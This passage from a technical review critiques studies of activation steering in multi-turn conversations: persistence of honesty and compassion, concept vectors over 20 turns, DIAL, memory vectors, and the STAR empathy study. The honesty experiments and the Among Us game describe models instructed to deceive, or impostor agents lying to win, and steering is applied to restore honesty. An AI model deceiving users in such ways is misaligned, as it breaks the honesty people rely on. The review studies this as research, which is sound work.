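As before, $\rho$ is the activation's position along the steering direction and $m$ is the boundary. With $m = 0$ and a coefficient of 1, an activation at $\rho = -1$ moves to its mirror image at +1. With the coefficient of 4 used in the honesty test, the same activation moves to +7, while an activation at $\rho = -0.1$ moves only to +0.7.

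The fixed vector and both selective methods kept the model honest for 5 turns and compassionate for 10. In the honesty test, all three preserved coherence and gave results close to those of a model with an honest system prompt. In the compassion test, coherence declined over the 10 turns with the fixed vector but held up with the selective methods.

The methods differed most in how much the model repeated itself. In the compassion test, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to about 18% by turn 9 with the fixed vector. It rose less with target projection and stayed stable with mirror projection. In the honesty test, it remained below 5% for every method.

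The researchers also counted how often a reply reused sentences from earlier turns. This measure rises in any long conversation, because each new sentence has more earlier ones to resemble. If a sentence had a 1% chance of resembling any given earlier sentence, it would have an 18% chance of resembling at least one of 20 and an 84% chance of resembling at least one of 180. Steered conversations therefore need to be compared with unsteered ones. In the honesty test, mirror projection stayed close to the level of the honest model, while the fixed vector produced the most reuse.

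A fixed vector shifts activations by the same amount whether the model's replies are already kind or still cold. By the fifth sympathetic reply, the earlier conversation may make further sympathy more likely even without steering. The selective methods make smaller corrections or none as activations cross the boundary, which may be why the model repeated fewer of its consoling phrases with these methods.

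In the second model, Qwen3.6 27B, the traits were also more stable with steering than without it. But in the compassion test, another copy of the model being tested always played the user. A real person might complain after hearing the same reassurance three times, which could break the repetition, or might leave.

### Ordinary vectors lost fluency over 20 turns

Xenos and colleagues ran a longer test on Qwen3 8B with five AxBench concepts, including islands, mathematical operations and negative criticism of art. They tested each method in 30 conversations of 20 turns. The first turn was an ordinary steering test. The next 19 user messages followed a fixed sequence that referred to earlier replies without naming the subject, so it could follow any opening request.

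Every method was tuned on the first turn, and the cache was kept throughout the conversation. An LLM judge scored each reply from 0 to 2 on concept and on fluency, and a reply counted as successful if it scored at least 1 on both. The table gives the percentage of successful replies in the first three turns and in the last three.

| Method | Shows the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected vector | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
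| Linear-AcT | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| Difference of means | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| Zou and colleagues' method | 30 → 34 | 39 → 6 | 15 → 2 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

The projected vector comes from the researchers' own method, contrastive covariance steering. Linear-AcT shifts and rescales the numbers in the activations at several layers.

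With difference-of-means steering, about half the replies showed the concept at the start of the conversation and about half still did at the end, but fluency collapsed as the model began repeating the same phrases. With the projected vector, replies also lost some fluency while showing the concept slightly more often. With the system prompt, replies stayed fluent but mentioned the concept less and less.

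The projected vector's advantage over the difference of means is too large to be chance, but its final 9-point lead over the system prompt could be chance. Each final percentage comes from 90 replies. Even if those replies were independent, the standard error of the lead would be about 6.4 points, and replies from the same conversation are not independent. Xenos and colleagues say their method overtakes the prompt by turn 20, but 30 conversations are too few to establish this.

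The comparison also put prompting at a disadvantage, because the system prompt included the request for the concept only once, in one short sentence, whereas steering applied the vector throughout the conversation. Repeating that sentence in each user message would have been a fairer test of prompting and added only a few words per turn.

After the first turn, the judge stopped checking whether replies were relevant to the user's message, so a reply that ignored the question and talked fluently about islands would have counted as a success. This probably favoured strong steering, because human raters in the single-turn study often scored replies steered with the projected vector as less relevant than unsteered ones.

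### DIAL over ten turns

DIAL, the adapter that learns from the model's own response to an instruction, also weakened as the conversation went on. *DIAL* joined ten AxBench requests into one conversation and gave the concept only once. The concept score fell from 1.13 out of 2 at turn 2 to 0.69 at turn 10. Even so, the adapter's overall score at turn 10 was 0.75, compared with 0.25 for prompting.

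(The overall score can exceed the concept score because it also counts relevance and fluency.)

DIAL reads the instruction separately from the conversation and can adjust every token, so the instruction doesn't become more distant as the conversation grows. The decline probably has to do with training, because the adapter was trained only on single replies, and the activations in the tenth turn of a conversation may differ from any in its training. Apart from the current activation, the adapter also has direct access only to the instruction and the 16 most recent edited activations, so anything older can affect its edits only through the current activation.

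A variant, apparently trained on longer contexts, kept its score between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the ten turns. If that training was the only change, the weakening came from the training data and can be avoided in long conversations. Developers would then need to include long conversations when they build the steering method, as well as when they test it.

DIAL is also selective, since it leaves an activation alone once that activation passes a learned threshold. Selectivity therefore doesn't guarantee that steered behaviour will last. If the threshold is too low for activations in a long conversation, the adapter will change them too little.

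### How does this compare with the drift of prompts?

An instruction at the start of a conversation may fade as the conversation grows, because it receives a smaller share of the model's attention. Suppose the instruction has 10 tokens, each of which attracts 20 times as much attention as an ordinary token. It receives half of the attention when there are 200 other tokens in the context, and about 3% when there are 6,000. Real attention is less uniform, and a model can learn to keep attending to its system prompt. A steering vector isn't diluted in this way, because its size doesn't depend on the length of the context.

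Models also drift without steering. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its assigned persona within eight rounds of talking to another copy of itself. Frisch and Giulianelli found that some personality profiles stayed more consistent than others when GPT-3.5 agents talked to each other.

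Drift also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* measured drift in three models by projecting their activations onto a direction associated with the usual assistant persona. The models drifted most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy and generally stayed stable in coding. In some writing conversations they moved back towards the assistant persona. One of the three was Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in the compassion test. An emotional conversation is therefore a harder test of whether steering can hold a trait than a coding conversation, in which almost any method could look stable.

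Prompting declined far less in Xenos and colleagues' test than in DIAL's. The scores aren't directly comparable, but differences between the conversations probably explain part of the gap. In Xenos and colleagues' 20-turn test, every follow-up continued the same subject, so earlier replies about islands made the model more likely to mention islands again. Each turn in DIAL's test was a new request, so earlier replies did less to sustain the prompted behaviour.

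Combining prompting and steering might prevent both kinds of failure. In single-turn tests, DIAL with a prompt scored higher than either alone. Over many turns, repeating the prompt could preserve the instruction's meaning while a weaker vector keeps the instruction's effect from fading. But the text could also become repetitive sooner, because both would push the model in the same direction.

### Why do the results differ?

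The four tests asked steering to do quite different things.

| Test | Turns | User messages | What steering had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 5 | Scripted questions about one failure | Overcome an instruction to deceive |
| Compassion | 10 | Written by an unsteered copy of the model | Overcome an instruction to be dismissive |
| Projected vector | 20 | Fixed follow-ups on one subject | Insert a concept into every reply |
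| DIAL | 10 | A new request each turn | Insert a concept into every reply |

The model is normally honest and compassionate when it has no malicious prompt, so steering was returning it to familiar behaviour. Making a model mention islands in 20 consecutive replies to questions about something else is a more unusual change, because models seldom do this. Repetition is also more likely with a single concept, which has a small vocabulary, than with honest answers about new parts of a failure, which supply new facts each time.

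How well the vector works at the start also matters. In Xenos and colleagues' test, the difference-of-means vector gave fluent text in only 65% of replies during the first three turns, so it could tolerate little further damage. The honesty study used settings chosen to keep at least 90% of the coherence of an unsteered model with a good system prompt. A fixed vector could therefore do well in the honesty study and collapse in Xenos and colleagues' test, even though both used the same basic operation.

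The decoding method may have made this difference larger. Xenos and colleagues always took the most probable next token and applied no penalty for repetition. Suppose each token in a loop has a 60% probability. A model that always takes the most probable token will never leave the loop, whereas one that samples has only a 0.6% chance of staying in it for ten more tokens. The honesty study sampled its tokens but gave extra weight to the most likely ones.

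All these tests of steering vectors used coefficients chosen on single turns. Such a coefficient could become too strong later in a conversation if the cached effects of earlier steering add to the current steering. Xenos and colleagues say the ordinary methods decline "under persistent KV caching", but they didn't run the same conversations with a recomputed cache, so their results can't show that the cache caused the decline.

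The honesty study gives one reason to suspect the repeated text more than the cache. The fixed vector kept activations displaced by a roughly constant amount from turn to turn, even as repetition increased. If cache contamination were steadily adding to the push along the steering direction, the displacement should have grown.

The other reason is that steered tokens can fill most of the context after a single reply. Suppose a conversation has a 100-token system prompt, 20-token user messages and 300-token replies, and the researcher steers only the replies. Steered tokens make up 71% of the context at the end of the first reply and 92% at the start of the twentieth. If attention were spread evenly, most of the contamination would already be present on the first turn, where the researcher tunes the coefficient. That makes it hard to explain a fall in fluency from 65% to 13% by contamination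 alone, whereas repeated phrases can keep accumulating over later turns.

Neither argument is decisive, because contamination could cause damage in directions other than the steering vector's, and the model may attend mostly to steered tokens that are particularly disruptive. Recomputing the cache between turns would settle the question. If the remaining problem is repetition in the text, clean keys and values will help only a little, and choosing the coefficient on multi-turn conversations would work better.

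### What can a vector carry without the earlier conversation?

Jumle's memory experiment removes the earlier conversation's text and cache, then adds a stored vector in a new session. This shows what a vector can preserve without the earlier conversation, though it differs from carry-over because the intervention resumes.

Suppose a user says "I can't stand jazz music" and then asks for new music to explore. Jumle runs the model with and without the first statement, subtracts the activations at three late layers, and stores the average difference with a summary of the topic. In a later session, it adds the difference back only if the topic is similar.

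The tests used 41 statements and two Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. With the vectors, at most 15% of replies used a fact correctly and coherently, compared with 96% to 98% when the statement was in the context. At a higher strength, both models repeated themselves in 82% of the replies that needed the fact. When asked for the name of a dog called Pepper, a model typically just repeated "Pepper" over and over.

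Jumle's explanation is that attention can retrieve the part of a fact in the context that each new question requires, while a stored vector adds the same average effect regardless of the question. A general preference, such as being vegetarian, survives this averaging better because it affects most questions about food in a similar way.

Even then, stored preferences moved replies in the right direction by only 0.20 in the smaller model and 0.11 in the larger one, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.72 and 0.81 when the preference was in the context. When the strength was doubled, the original judge rated 61% of the smaller model's replies and 41% of the larger model's as incoherent. Three judges from other model families were less strict and found gains of 0.36 and 0.28 at that strength. The useful range of strengths therefore depends partly on how strict the judge is about awkward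 replies.

The wrong comparison could reverse a preference. When Jumle subtracted the activations for "I'm a huge jazz fan", the shared topic cancelled and the vector moved replies away from jazz, by about 0.25 on the larger model. Subtracting the average for similar complaints about other kinds of music instead cancelled the complaint and left the topic of jazz, so the model recommended the music the user disliked, with a shift of 0.37 in the wrong direction. Similarly, Stolfo and colleagues' vector for avoiding a word made that word more likely.

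The topic check left about 98% of replies to unrelated prompts exactly as they would have been without the memory. Without the check, only 6% of the smaller model's replies and 10% of the larger model's were unchanged. A similar check could keep a vector from affecting unrelated parts of a long conversation, but these tests used separate replies of at most 120 tokens, not a conversation that moved between topics.

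This suggests using a vector to maintain a manner such as patience through a long conversation, while keeping facts about the user in the text, where the model can attend to them. It also suggests that clearing the cache does less harm if the text survives, because the model can reconstruct the facts from it. If the text is lost too, continued steering won't restore the facts.

### Longer conversations and agents

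The 20-turn test contains at most 6,000 generated tokens, or about 4,500 English words, because each reply is limited to 300 tokens. This is a large improvement on testing one reply, but a person can exceed it in an afternoon of working with an assistant. A collaboration that lasts for days may also involve long documents, changes of subject and breaks during which the system discards its cache.

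The honesty study included one test with agents, in which language models played the social deduction game Among Us. Two players are impostors who have to deceive the others, the crewmates. The researchers steered only the impostors towards honesty. On Llama 3.3 70B, the crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with target projection and to 80% with mirror projection. Steering also raised the win rate by a large margin on Qwen3.6 27B.

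This is useful evidence that steering can affect an agent's behaviour during a task in which lying helps it win. But a lost game doesn't mean that an impostor told the truth, because steering might also have made it worse at playing. The researchers reject this explanation, arguing that their two selective methods restore honesty without a measurable loss of ability. Their own benchmark results contradict that claim for one of the two, target projection, which lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 82.2% to 65.8% when used to steer for honesty.

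Mirror projection lowered the same score only to 78.9%, so its 80% win rate is better evidence of induced honesty than target projection's 95%. To see whether the honesty lasted, the researchers would need to score the impostors' statements at different stages of the game. An impostor that confessed in the first discussion would lose quickly, and the win rate would be the same whether steering could have kept it honest for another 5 turns or 50.

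For conversations longer than 20 turns, Xenos and colleagues suggest reducing the steering strength over time. That could suit their projected vector, with which the model kept expressing the concept but wrote less fluently. It would be wrong for the version of DIAL trained on single replies, because its effect was already fading. A schedule would therefore have to depend on the model's output, which requires measuring both the behaviour and the repetition during the conversation.

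## How do the three limitations show in one published study?

All three limitations appear in *From Passive to Persuasive* (Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo, 2025), a study that aimed to make Llama 3.1 8B more empathetic and more cooperative in negotiation. Its method, STAR (Steering via Attribution and Representation), computes a difference-of-means vector from a few written examples and uses attribution patching to decide where to add it. Steering clearly made the model's bargaining messages more polite. There is much less evidence that the traced layer was the right one, or that steering made the model more empathetic over several replies.

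The researchers knew about these limits. In a supplement to the first version, from November 2025, they write that "the technique depends on well-curated contrastive examples and manual tracing", and that they relied on short prompts and limited human feedback. They revised the paper in 2026 and made stronger claims about long conversations, although many of the numbers stayed the same. (The same team had already traced and steered emotional expression in this model in an earlier paper, Chebrolu, Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Conversations*.)

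### What went into the vector

STAR targets four behaviours. Emotional support and emotional disclosure (talking about one's own feelings) are for conversations between friends, while counter-offers and strategic politeness are for a buyer haggling over a second-hand item. The revised paper has four seed pairs, which Chebrolu and colleagues "manually constructed based on real instances" in their two datasets of text messages and marketplace negotiations. According to the first version, GPT-4 then wrote at least ten more examples for each category.

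This procedure avoids some of the confounds described earlier. The researchers made all the texts the same length in tokens, so the vector shouldn't encode length. GPT-4 wrote most of the examples on both sides, so authorship hardly differs between them. Unlike multiple-choice questions, the seeds resemble the messages the model will have to answer.

But GPT-4 wrote the ten variations in each set from a single seed. Suppose the supportive seed begins "I'm so sorry" and the neutral one doesn't. If GPT-4 keeps this difference in every variation, all the positive examples apologise and none of the negative ones do, so the vector includes the apology at full strength.

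The negative examples are neutral texts, which creates a second problem. Supportive messages are usually also more emotional, personal and warm than neutral ones. The automatic measures count emotional words, first-person pronouns and polite phrases, so scores would rise even if the vector added only warmth, and a cheerful reply to someone whose house has flooded could score well.

The negotiation results suggest that something like this happened. In the first version, the researchers say they steered the buyer with the counter-offer vector. Its most visible effect was on politeness. The share of messages expressing gratitude rose from 15% to 44%, and the share with a direct statement such as "I want it for 50" fell from 48% to 19%. Perhaps the counter-offer examples were more polite than the neutral texts. The revised paper reports the same percentages and treats politeness as a target in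 its own right.

### From 64 probes to layers 2, 3 and 4

The researchers chose the layers using 64 cloze probes, which are short texts that stop just before a revealing word. In one, somebody reports that floods destroyed entire villages, and the reply begins "That's", with "devastating" as the sympathetic completion. In another, a child was killed in protests, and the unsympathetic completion is "fine".

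Attribution patching needs two runs with different activations. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations on a prompt can't depend on the word that follows. The contrast therefore has to come from differences between the prompts. If the printed examples are typical, those differences have little to do with empathy, because floods and a child's death both call for sympathy. The heat map could partly show where the model distinguishes a flood from a protest.

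The bargaining probes have the same weakness. An offer of $120 for an item listed at $150 is paired with "possible", while an offer of $250 instead of $300 is paired with "impossible", even though the first buyer is asking for a larger percentage discount. One of the probes listed under negotiation is about an article on the causes of crime.

Of the 32 layers, the tracing pointed to layer 2 for emotional support and counter-offers, layer 3 for disclosure and layer 4 for politeness. In each case the chosen layer scored well above the runner-up (3.84 against 1.21 for emotional support). Chebrolu and colleagues reasonably argue that such gaps rule out noise, but a consistent score can still measure something other than what was intended.

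In Raj's study and in *ORBIT*, steering this model worked best much later, between layers 12 and 16. Those studies steered other behaviours, so empathy could be an exception, though that would be surprising because most of the model's processing of a sentence happens after layer 4.

For emotional support and disclosure, the tracing also pointed to the last 15 tokens of the prompt. But the flood probe has only about 14 tokens, if each word and punctuation mark counts as one, so the last 15 tokens cover the whole text. In a real conversation they would cover only the end of the latest message, and a probe this short can't show that the end matters more than the beginning.

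The researchers also give two different descriptions of the final step. In one, they add the vector to the last tokens of the prompt, and in the other, to the last tokens of the output. The honesty study described earlier shows how much this choice can matter.

### Does the location explain the gain?

Chebrolu and colleagues test the value of tracing by comparing STAR with "global" steering, which adds the same vector at every layer and every token. If STAR does better, they attribute the difference to where it steers.

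The comparison also changes the amount of steering. In a 100-token negotiation, STAR adds the vector 100 times, at one layer, while global steering adds it 3,200 times, across 32 layers. For emotional support, the figures are 15 and 3,200. Additions at the same token accumulate in the residual stream, so with a coefficient of 2, STAR adds 2 times the vector to a steered token, while global steering has added 64 times the vector by the last layer. Global steering also uses a vector from layer 2 in layers where the same direction may mean something else. It could therefore do worse because it adds too much of the vector or because the vector doesn't suit the other layers, even if layer 2 had no special role.

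Even so, global steering came close to STAR on several measures. The table shows the percentage of buyers' messages that had each feature when the model wrote only one reply.

| Feature | Unsteered | Prompt | Global steering | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 15 | 38 | 41 | 44 |
| Indirect requests | 11 | 24 | 33 | 37 |
| Hedges, such as "maybe" | 22 | 33 | 31 | 41 |
| Apologies | 8 | 18 | 20 | 31 |
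| Directness | 48 | 30 | 22 | 19 |
| Dismissiveness | 23 | 12 | 11 | 9 |

STAR differs from the unsteered model on every feature, and the differences are too large to be chance. This is the study's most solid result, and it shows that a vector made from a few seeds and added at a very early layer can change how a model bargains. But global steering raised gratitude by 26 points, compared with 29 for STAR, and indirect requests by 22 points, compared with 26. Only hedging and apologising depended much on how the researchers added the vector.

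The change in manners had little effect on the bargaining. Buyers reached agreement in 4.2% of conversations with STAR and 3.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With STAR, the average price moved 0.52% in the buyer's favour, whereas without steering it moved 0.31% against the buyer. That difference is statistically significant, but a prompt moved the price almost as far in the buyer's favour (0.40%).

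The prompt baseline may be weak. The paper calls the steered model Llama-3.1-8B and its conversation partner Mistral-7B-Instruct. If the missing "Instruct" means the researchers steered the base model, which isn't trained to follow instructions, a system prompt would control it poorly. That would help explain why human raters scored its prompted replies below its unsteered ones.

Some of the first version's comparisons with the prompt also look faulty. For single replies, it reports the share of words that are first-person pronouns as 0.50 with steering, 0.45 without it and 0.03 with the prompt. Half the words in a normal message can't be "I", "me" or "my", so the first two figures are probably counts on a different scale. Comparing steered with unsteered replies may still be valid, but comparing either with the prompted replies isn't.

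### Two replies under four conditions

For the longer tests, Mistral and Llama continued a conversation from one of the datasets. Mistral wrote first, Llama replied, Mistral answered, Llama replied again and Mistral finished. The researchers could steer either of Llama's two replies, both or neither:

- UU: they steered neither reply.
- US: they steered only the second.
- SU: they steered only the first.
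- SS: they steered both.

(Some captions in the revised paper describe the letters as two agents, each steered or unsteered. That conflicts with the method, in which only Llama receives the vector.)

This design has an advantage over the longer tests in the previous section because SU includes a reply written after steering has stopped. But it covers only two replies from the steered model, so it doesn't test what happens by the tenth or twentieth turn.

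In the emotional conversations, the score for positive sentiment was about 0.78 whether the researchers steered both replies or neither, and 0.33 with the prompt. The prompt probably caused this gap by making the replies less positive, since the vector had no effect that this measure could detect.

The same problem affects politeness, which scored 0.19 with the prompt and between 0.64 and 0.68 both with and without steering. The researchers say in the revised paper's introduction that politeness gains are about 20 times larger over several turns (+0.46) than in single replies (+0.021). A gain of 0.46 fits the gap between steering and the prompt, but the gain over the unsteered model is at most 0.04, about twice the single-reply figure. The single-reply figure was probably also measured against the unsteered model, because differences that small appear in the first version's comparison with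 unsteered replies and not in its comparison with the prompt.

The paper's first version supports this reading. In it, Chebrolu and colleagues write that the effects were weaker over several turns. They compared steered and unsteered conversations on 42 measures across the two emotional behaviours and marked three differences as significant. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about two such differences.

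In negotiation, however, steering both replies changed the buyer's manner. The first four columns of figures below give the reported percentages. The last column gives an estimate of what steering one reply would produce if its effect ended with that reply.

| Feature | Neither (UU) | First only (SU) | Second only (US) | Both (SS) | One reply, no carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 18 | 39 | 44 | 51 | 37 |
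| Indirect requests | 12 | 26 | 39 | 45 | 30 |
| Hedges | 25 | 34 | 43 | 48 | 38 |
| Apologies | 10 | 19 | 28 | 36 | 24 |
| Directness | 47 | 35 | 26 | 21 | 35 |

The SU column could be evidence of carry-over. If the percentages describe only the second reply, gratitude was at 39% after the researchers had stopped steering, compared with 18% without any steering. That is 21 of the 33 points that continuous steering added. But the researchers evaluated both single replies and whole conversations, and it is unclear from the tables which of these the percentages describe.

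Suppose instead that a conversation counts if either reply contains the feature. An unsteered rate of 18% per conversation then means about 9.4% per reply, since 1 − 0.906² = 0.18. A steered rate of 51% means 30% per reply. Without carry-over, a conversation with one steered reply would show gratitude 1 − 0.906 × 0.70 = 37% of the time, and the reported figure is 39%. For the other features in the table, steering only the first reply produced no more change than this estimate predicts. The calculation assumes that the two replies are independent and equally easy to steer, so it doesn't rule out carry-over, but the figures can be explained without it.

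### What can 200 rated items show?

After practising on 75 other items, three people rated each of 200 items per domain on a five-point scale for content, fit with the conversation, emotional quality and naturalness. Their ratings agreed well. But the 200 empathy items covered nine conditions, so each condition had only 10 to 46 items.

For single replies, the overall score was 3.53 with STAR, 2.76 with global steering, 2.54 without steering and 2.20 with the prompt. After correction for the number of tests, STAR's leads over global steering and the prompt were significant, but its 0.99-point lead over the unsteered model was not. That lead is large and may well be real, and it matters most for judging whether steering improved the replies. The two significant leads are weaker evidence of that, because global steering used a very different dose and the prompt made the replies worse.

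In the longer conversations, no difference was significant. Steering both replies scored 3.44 overall and steering neither scored 3.08, a gap of 0.36 based on 38 and 24 items. The reported test statistic of 0.94 implies a standard error of 0.36/0.94 = 0.38 and a standard deviation of about 1.47. The sample-size formula from the section on short tests then gives

$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 1.47^2}{0.36^2} \approx 270$$

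items per condition. With 38 and 24, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.1 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 points in favour of the unsteered model to 1.1 points in favour of STAR, so the ratings are compatible with a large benefit or with slight harm.

Chebrolu and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and call these results suggestive. They are less cautious about naturalness. Steering only the first reply scored 3.88, the highest of the longer conditions, and they suggest that early steering sets a natural tone that carries forward. With so few items, one of the five conditions could easily score highest by chance.

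### Controls that would test the remaining claims

Testing the claim about location requires a layer sweep. The researchers could compute a vector from the same examples at layers 2, 8, 14 and 20, tune the coefficient separately at each, and compare the results. If layer 14 did as well as layer 2, the tracing would have added nothing. They could also repeat global steering with the coefficient divided by 32. This would match the total dose for negotiation, where STAR already steers every token.

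Adding a random vector of the same length would show how much of the change in manners could come from any disturbance. To test the examples, somebody else could write new seeds for the same behaviours. The negative texts should include some that are warm but unhelpful, such as a cheerful reply that ignores the other person's problem. If the resulting vector still made replies more supportive, that would be better evidence of empathy than a rise in emotional words.

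Scoring only Llama's second reply in the conversations would show whether the higher politeness under SU is carry-over. Every claim about steering should use the unsteered model as its baseline, with the prompt reported separately.

Better human evidence needn't take many more ratings. Rating 200 items three times each takes 600 ratings. The same number would cover 300 items from each of two conditions with one rater per item, which is close to the sample size needed to detect a 0.36-point difference, although single ratings are noisier than majority votes.

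The experiments should also include a second steered model. Cadile describes a separate project on steering empathy in an online comment. He reports that he could detect empathy very well, but how well steering worked depended on the model. A safety-trained Qwen model stayed coherent when he added or removed empathy, while an uncensored model called Dolphin became incoherent when he tried to remove it. The directions he found in different models were almost unrelated. He describes his synthetic pairs as clean but artificial.
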